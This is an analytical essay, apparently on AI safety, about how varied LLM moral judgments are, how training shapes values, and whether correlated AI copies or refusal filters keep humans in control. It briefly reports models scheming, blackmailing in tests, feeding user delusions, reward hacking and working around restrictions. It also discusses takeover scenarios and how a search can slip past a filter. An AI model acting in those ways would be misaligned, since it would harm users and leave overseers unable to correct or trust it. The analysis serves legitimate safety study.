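*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. To stop the models from recognising the posts, the researchers had another model retell each one in plainer terms and dropped any that still sounded like the forum. They then asked each model about each dilemma once for every comment people had left on it, about 32 times on average, and compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did.

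The gap was small when nearly all people agreed and grew as they became more divided. It reached about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models when people split almost evenly. Russo and colleagues conclude that models fail to capture human disagreement in the cases where people most need advice.

The growing gap is weaker evidence about one model than it sounds, because any consistent person would show the same pattern. Suppose someone always sides with the majority and never changes her mind. Her answers would differ from the crowd's by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree with her and by 45 points when 55 percent do, so she would look less human as opinion divided. The growing gap therefore gives no reason to think that the model's verdicts on divisive cases are strange.

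Russo and colleagues also combined the ten models into a "council" by taking each answer from a model chosen at random. This reduced the gap, but it was still about 30 points where people split almost evenly, so the council's answers to those dilemmas typically split something like 80 to 20. Two answers drawn from an 80–20 split contradict each other 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), compared with 50 percent for an even split. A mixed group of models therefore disagreed noticeably less than the Reddit users did on these everyday but contested cases.

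The narrowness may arise partly because training exaggerates the most common view in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. When 60 percent of the training answers were Democratic, a Llama model gave the Democratic answer on 72 percent of the questions where it matched either party. On questions that divided people by education, an 80 percent majority in the training answers became a 97 percent majority in the model's answers. When the models could reason before answering, they stayed much closer to the training mixture. Training on verdicts from a crowd that splits 70 to 30 may therefore produce a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer.

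The variation that remains in a single model's answers is partly systematic. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 of the forum's dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. When a model had given the same verdict consistently, the alterations mostly didn't change it. The verdicts that flipped were those that had already varied between attempts, and they tended to be on dilemmas open to more than one reasonable judgement.

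Models also give a narrower range of reasons than people do. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same for both, but autonomy made up 22 percent of models' mentions and under 6 percent of people's. Machidon and colleagues found a similar pattern on clearer cases, where the principles chosen by the leading models overlapped by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.42 for people.

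Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think such results partly come from how researchers ask, because a short answer to a dilemma leaves out much of what the respondent could have said. They took 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider, and asked models to write their own lists. The lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. In a harder comparison, points that only models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

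The test may be too easy. Mistral 7B, one of the models that did badly on the Reddit posts, covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests that the automated judge's scoring was generous. A model can also identify a consideration without giving it weight. DeepSeek can surely explain why a patient's drinking might matter, but it still gave the kidney to the younger patient every time. Still, Zhu and Lazar show that a narrow set of stated reasons is poor evidence that a model has never learned the others.

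### A hundred copies of BERT

In the classic experiment *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training and differed only by chance. On ordinary test questions they scored almost the same, between 83.6 and 84.8 percent correct.

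The researchers then gave the copies sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, one copy got every answer wrong and another got 66.2 percent right. Some copies had probably learned to check whether the two sentences used the same words, which works well enough on ordinary questions.

This is a small-scale example of the same problem as value underdetermination, but in grammar. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training equally well and that the network has no strong bias towards any of them. They think reducing the variation may require learners with stronger built-in biases, like the one that leads people to name a dax by its shape. The copies shared the same pretraining, so their differences arose entirely in a short final stage. But BERT was tiny by current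 standards, and its errors did not involve moral judgments.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at that scale for the moral verdicts of a current model. The nearest equivalent is a check by Liu and colleagues, who repeated the whole procedure for their survey-trained models with three random seeds and calculated how much the models' overall leaning towards one party varied. The variation was small, with a typical standard deviation between 0.012 and 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the training method.

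However, Liu and colleagues measured it only on reworded versions of questions that the training had covered. BERT's copies also looked alike on what they had been trained to do. The overall leaning can hide disagreement too. If two copies each side with the Democrats on half the questions, both score 0.5, even if one does so on the first hundred questions and the other on the second hundred. Three seeds are also too few to reveal a rare bad copy.

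Other experiments looked at reward models, which help shape a language model's behavior by scoring its answers during training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models built on the same small model and trained on the same human preferences gave identical answers quite different scores. The average variance was above 4, a typical spread of about two points. This doesn't prove that training with them would produce different values, because a reward model that adds two points to every score still ranks the answers in the same order.

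*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on the same human preferences but built on different language models. Those built on Llama and Gemma rated one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. They differed in how they ranked words related to agency, such as "achievement", against words related to communion, such as "love". More preference data narrowed the difference, but reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. Training on the same preferences evidently doesn't erase what a model learned earlier.

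Even small differences late in pretraining may affect which requests a model refuses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites an experiment in which branches of one training run differed only in their final pretraining data. After identical later training, the branches refused different requests.

These results make it plausible that models trained alike would disagree on new moral cases, but they don't show by how much. A proper test would repeat the BERT experiment with a modern model, training dozens of copies on the same specification with different seeds and testing them on dilemmas that the specification doesn't cover. A developer could do this for the later stages of training at moderate cost.

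### How the results fit together

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that model *i* approves of some act, and let *p̄* be the average of these probabilities over all the models. Pick two models at random, allowing the same one twice, and take one answer from each. The answers differ with probability

2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + 2 × variance of *p*ᵢ

The average on the right measures how often a model contradicts itself, and the variance measures how much the models differ from each other. If three models always approve and two never do, no model contradicts itself, so the average is zero. The variance is 0.24, so the answers differ 48 percent of the time, as often as in a human population that splits 60 to 40.

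Dickerson and colleagues found that models were far more consistent than people, while Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that models rarely agreed with each other. Both results can hold because the first concerns a model's agreement with itself and the second its agreement with other models. In the spring 2026 test of five models, too, each model changed its verdict on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios in three attempts, so most of the disagreement between companies' models was probably stable.

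Neither term of the formula measures how far the models are from people. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of something and every model rejects it, the models agree perfectly with one another but are all in the human minority. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found a milder version of this, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Compared with a representative sample of American adults, most models gave more weight to the concerns that liberals emphasise and less to those of conservatives. Models from different companies also differed from one another, but every major company's models moved further from the American average as they became larger and more capable. The study used few questions and describes its results as preliminary.

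Leaning liberal is well within the limits of human disagreement, so this drift isn't dangerous in itself. But it means that as models improve, they could more easily pass a test of how much they disagree with each other while moving further from the people they serve. Their errors would also be harder to notice, because no model would give a different answer.

Leanings can spread between models without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings and trained smaller models on their answers to maths, general knowledge and common-sense questions. Two of the smaller models came from other companies or institutes. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but the smaller models still picked up a trace of the original models' views. The original models in each pair were 63 points apart on average, and the smaller models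 trained on their answers were between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart. The effect is small, but developers often train new models on the output of older ones, which could make different companies' models more alike.

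## Would the limits on human disagreement hold for a superhuman AI?

Disagreement among people mostly stays within limits because they share a psychology, grow up in cultures that forbid some acts, make many of their mistakes independently and have little power as individuals. A superhuman AI might have weaker forms of some of these limits, since it would know human psychology from reading and its training would take the place of an upbringing. But its copies would tend to make the same mistakes, and it would by definition have more power than any person.

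### Human characters or alien drives

Optimists think that a language model picks up much of human psychology from human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many characters in its training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant, so talking to a chatbot is something like talking to a character in a story. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode, the AI researcher Owain Evans similarly guesses that most of the purposeful behaviour in models comes from such characters, with no alien agent hiding underneath. A possible exception is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task properly.

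Yudkowsky and Soares expect something much stranger. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they give the example of a squirrel hiding nuts. This makes the squirrel more likely to survive the winter, but it probably acts on an urge, because evolution could produce an urge far more easily than an animal that plans ahead. The human taste for sugar developed in the same way. Sweet food was usually nourishing until people learned to make sweets, and then the taste started to harm them.

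Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training also strengthens whatever produces good behaviour most easily. A model that earns high scores by pleasing its users may acquire an urge to flatter them instead of a wish to help them, since both fit the training data. The difference becomes important once the model is more intelligent and has more options. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they accept that human text makes human concepts more likely to influence an AI's drives, but say this "doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, which is far more likely than the complete works of Shakespeare but still hopeless. The comparison assumes that training is very unlikely to produce good values to begin with, which optimists dispute.

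As evidence, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists several incidents. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT fed some users' delusions, even though it will readily explain that doing so is harmful. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that all of these behaviours are human ones, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They add that most chatbots, like most people, rarely behave this way.

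Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, are right that the list is poor evidence for alien drives. But human-like behaviour isn't reassuring in itself, because human behaviour includes Hitler's. A model that can imitate any character in human writing can imitate the worst of them, and Evans finds that further training can change which character a model plays even when every training example looks harmless. A model that explains why encouraging delusions is wrong and then encourages them resembles the psychopathic offenders whose moral verdicts were normal. It has the human concept but may lack the concern that usually goes with it.

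Some evidence suggests that the training models get after pretraining makes them less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what 208,021 people did in hundreds of psychology experiments. Models nearly always predicted people better before this training than after it. In the Qwen family, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in an older generation to 0.16 in a recent one. These effects are small, and most of the experiments weren't about morality. Some of the lost likeness was probably human error, which isn't worth keeping. Binz and colleagues also found that training a model on data from such experiments made it better at predicting people in new ones, so developers could make models more human-like if they wanted to.

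Even a perfect copy of human psychology might restrain an AI less than it restrains people. Milgram's volunteers obeyed the experimenter less often when they had to touch the victim, and an AI that acts through text and code is always at a distance from the people it affects.

### Training as an upbringing

Like Quintin Pope, Barnett and colleagues think AI training is more like an upbringing than like evolution, because it adjusts the network itself, much as learning changes a brain. They conclude that "you do get what you train for". In their example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to think so too.

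But lending at interest is a familiar case in that culture. Medieval Christian merchants grew up with such a prohibition, and some devised sets of contracts that together paid a fixed return, though no single contract counted as a loan. Others considered this plain usury. Their upbringing had settled that lending at interest was wrong, but not why, so they disagreed about the new contracts.

Unlike a parent, a developer can write down the culture it wants, test the result on millions of cases and correct the next version. It can also teach reasons, which may reduce value underdetermination, because two values that support the same verdicts often do so for different reasons. OpenAI is moving towards teaching reasons. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated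 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, and says it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

This also makes extrapolation more important, since the cases that instructions don't cover are mostly novel. Even clear restrictions don't always work. Anthropic reported the same month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

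People also keep one another's values in place after childhood. Someone who starts to talk approvingly of slavery will lose friends over it. A model has no friendships to keep its values in place, and whoever controls it can retrain it. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had lived under the Nazis for several years before they began shooting civilians, but a developer can change the culture a model learns from in days.

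### A million identical colleagues

A million copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so they may not be able to correct one another as a large group of independent judges can. Whether this makes them more dangerous depends on how many copies it takes to do serious harm.

Suppose that in some new situation, a model has one chance in a thousand of trying to seize control. If a million copies decided independently, about a thousand would try. If they all decided alike, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that none tried and a 0.1 percent chance that all did. The expected number of rebels is a thousand in both cases. Independent decisions are safer if the other copies can stop a thousand rebels, but it is safer for the copies to decide alike if a single rebel could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a deadly virus.

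Carlsmith hopes that future AIs will follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots. A few copies might then go wrong on strange inputs, but people could call on the vast majority of the others to help. This is plausible if only a few copies ever meet the strange inputs, but it would fail if every copy entered the same new situation at once, for example because a new law or a war changed all their instructions. Identical copies do have a clear advantage over people, because a developer who tests one copy learns about all of them.

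Using many different AIs would make their mistakes more independent, but this protects people only if some of the AIs care about people. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith imagines a world of AIs that want different office supplies, such as staples or thumbtacks. They might prevent any one AI from becoming a dictator, but none of them would have a reason to keep humans alive. The president who needs ten officials to falsify a vote count, by contrast, may find that some of them care about an honest election.

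### Can people correct an AI as its power grows?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will be only one chance to get the values of a very powerful AI right. People can test their methods only while the AI is still too weak to resist correction, and those methods must then work the first time on an AI that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues think there is a wide range between those two conditions. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. They argue that if AIs move through a similar range gradually, people can notice and correct problems, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which would kill their owners once fully grown, however fast they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has data on dragons to support the comparison.

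Gradual growth gives people more chances to learn, but they will learn about later dangers only if an AI that would misuse great power already misbehaves when it has less. Human history is not encouraging, since the neighbours of the Hamburg policemen could have watched them for years without foreseeing what they would later do.

Carlsmith also questions whether an AI would always try to take control once it could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing fully satisfies, so it would always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI *some* interest in taking over, but the risk of failure or an aversion to the means could outweigh it. This is a good objection as long as taking over is difficult, but as an AI's power grows, the risk of failure shrinks, and eventually only its aversion to the means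 restrains it.

### Choosing from ten options and from a million

Power also gives an agent more options, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *U* be the value of an option to an AI and *V* its value to a person. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is ρ, so an option that the AI values at *u* is worth ρ*u* to the person on average. If the AI picks its favourite of *N* options, the person expects

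ρ × (the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution).

That maximum is about 1.5 for ten options, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. The table's third column shows what the person gets if the correlation is always 0.9. In the last column, the correlation is 0.9 for the first ten options, which are familiar, and −0.5 for the rest.

| Number of options | Value of the pick to the AI | Value to the person, always 0.9 | Value to the person, −0.5 for new options |
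|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | −1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | −2.4 |

When the correlation is always 0.9, the person benefits from the AI's extra options. She would do slightly better choosing for herself, but her loss from the AI's different taste grows only from about 0.15 to 0.49, while what she gets rises from 1.4 to 4.4. This supports the optimist by showing that a small difference in values need not become a disaster when a powerful agent chooses.

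When the correlation is −0.5 for the new options, giving the AI more options makes her worse off. With a thousand options, the AI's favourite is a new one 99 percent of the time, so she expects (0.01 × 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.5) × 3.2, or about −1.6. Values can start to conflict like this when the new options include taking something from the other party. For example, two brothers who always want to see the same films may want opposite things from their father's will.

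Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic, because it makes very large differences in value extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens without this assumption. They write an option's apparent value as *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is an error, and suppose that an agent accepts only options whose apparent value is at least *t*. The effect of raising *t* depends on the error's tails, meaning how quickly the probability of errors falls as they get larger.

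If the tails are light enough, the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the tails are heavy, and sufficiently heavier than those of the true value, then

E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞.

The accepted options end up no better than options picked at random. They passed the threshold because of enormous errors, which are no evidence of true value. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

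Suppose one option in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it hugely attractive to the AI, by amounts that vary far more than anything the person cares about. Among ten familiar options, the chance that any has the flaw is about one in a thousand, so the AI and the person will almost always seem to agree. Among a million options, about a hundred have the flaw, and the AI will pick one of those. The person can then expect an average option, worth 0, instead of one worth 4.4.

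Penalising a model during reward training for moving away from its original behaviour is a common safeguard, but it doesn't solve this problem. If some terrible act mistakenly earns a reward of 1,000, a model that commits it once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by 1 and behaves normally the rest of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. Such a model could behave almost as before on average and still occasionally act far outside its original limits.

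The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they tested only two fairly small models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and show that light tails may not help if the two are related. For example, if errors occur only among mediocre options, a hard enough search will select mediocre options that look excellent.

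To learn whether the new options are good for a person, worthless or harmful, researchers would need evidence about the options themselves. An AI and the person could agree equally well on familiar cases in all three situations.

### Would another person's values be any safer?

Yudkowsky expects extreme choices to go badly unless an AI's values match ours in detail. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that losing one part of human values could make the future worthless. An AI that had nearly all our values but lacked our dislike of boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. One that valued feelings but didn't care whether they were about anything real might enjoy the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. One that cared about discoveries but not about experience might fill the universe with machines that discover things and feel nothing.

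Carlsmith tests this argument by applying it to people. He has friends who would approve of a future in which everyone was in blissful simulations, or repeated the best experience forever. If Yudkowsky is right, those friends would ruin the future by his standards. Someone might even have to regard her later self as a danger, because her values may change a little when she reads a book or falls in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned everything into paperclips. But he says anyone who fears AI values because they are slightly wrong has to explain why slightly different human values would be much safer.

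One possible explanation is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. A better explanation may be that most people care at least a little about what others want. In the calculation above, suppose the AI's own values are uncorrelated with the person's, but it adds one tenth of her valuation to its own. With a million options, she can then expect about 0.5 instead of 0. If the correlation were −0.5, the AI would have to give her valuation more than half the weight of its own before she gained anything. So a little kindness helps when an AI's own values are unrelated to people's, but it isn't enough when they seriously conflict.

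Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger lies in any one agent having unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they have relied partly on keeping anyone from becoming powerful enough to impose their own. In a December 2025 talk, he called making anyone an all-powerful dictator of the universe a "dicey game", and said he would not feel great about a human in that role either.

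This weakens the pessimist's argument that imperfect values alone make an AI unusually dangerous, but it also takes away the optimist's best evidence. People have been trustworthy despite their differences when others could resist them, but people whom nobody could easily resist have a much worse record.

### Is it enough for an AI to refuse?

In his 2025 essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith argues that an AI needs to follow instructions and not "go rogue" (for instance, by resisting shutdown or taking control), rather than have values good enough to run the universe. These goals are quite separate, because the usual argument that power helps with almost any aim implies that even an AI with perfect values would take over to put them into practice.

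Carlsmith thinks refusing tolerates more error because it works as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing to say. Nor is she trying to minimise the number of lies, since she won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies next week. Carlsmith compares ruling out lies to recognising an unfamiliar cat, which requires a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. An AI whose concept of honesty differed slightly from ours might therefore misjudge some odd cases without doing anything catastrophic. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong values ruin the future, but none showing that slightly wrong reasons for refusing would lead an AI to seize power.

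This is the strongest reply to the fragility argument, and it fits the human evidence well, since people with different ideas of honesty mostly refrain from fraud. The standard it sets for AI is also roughly what "trustworthy" has meant for people throughout the comparison.

A filter is much less reliable, however, when the AI is looking for a way past it. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a thousand. If the AI happens to consider a single harmful plan, the chance that it passes is 0.1 percent. If the AI searches through 10,000 harmful plans for one that passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that it finds one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. The medieval merchants did something similar when they looked for a profitable contract that wasn't technically a loan.

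Carlsmith thinks his proposal has two main problems. The first is that an AI with an ambitious goal may obey every prohibition and still find a harmful plan that none of them covers. Limiting the AI's options leaves fewer such plans to find. The second is how much weight to give the prohibitions. An AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when the reward is large enough, but one that values honesty above everything else combined may become so obsessed with the tiny chance of saying something false that it is useless. He thinks the weight has to be finite, so developers would have to get it about right.

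A reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that AIs would acquire such prohibitions as deeply as people do. The reader argued that people find it rewarding to think of themselves as good, whereas developers mostly train AIs to achieve results, so a rule against lying may remain an obstacle to the AI's main aim. The lost-wallet findings support the claim about people, since many employees seem to have returned the money because they didn't want to see themselves as thieves. It is an open question whether training could give an AI a similar motive. If the persona account is right, imitating a character with a conscience might provide one.

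People aren't a good model for every part of the proposal, though. Carlsmith wants AIs to accept being shut down or having their values changed, but people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. He suggests an AI might act as a conscientious objector, refusing an immoral order but not interfering when its developer retrains it. Some people come close to this, such as pacifists who go to prison quietly rather than fight, but few would also let the government alter their convictions.

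All of this assumes that the AI isn't behaving well just to mislead its testers. Carlsmith is very worried about such scheming, although by late 2025 he had seen no model whose reason for scheming was that it recognised its values as alien to ours. He hopes developers won't increase an AI's abilities and its opportunities for harm at the same time. They would test it thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more options, so that less would be new to it at each step.

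A questioner at Carlsmith's talk described how this could go wrong. A company invents a new kind of AI that works differently from its old one, which a rival has stolen. The company feels it has only two months to get the new AI working and put a million copies in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for one kind of AI might not work for another, and that such a race would be frightening. In the essay, he calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives "extremely scary" and says people should try very hard to avoid it.

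His proposal is therefore most convincing for AIs that are useful but still have few ways to take control. How long that lasts depends partly on how much power people give them. AI leaders disagreed about this in November 2026. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The heads of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

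That distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a million copies of one model that drive the cars, run the payrolls and manage the power stations. Each copy would only be completing a task, but together they could have more power than any government, without anyone having decided to give it to them.
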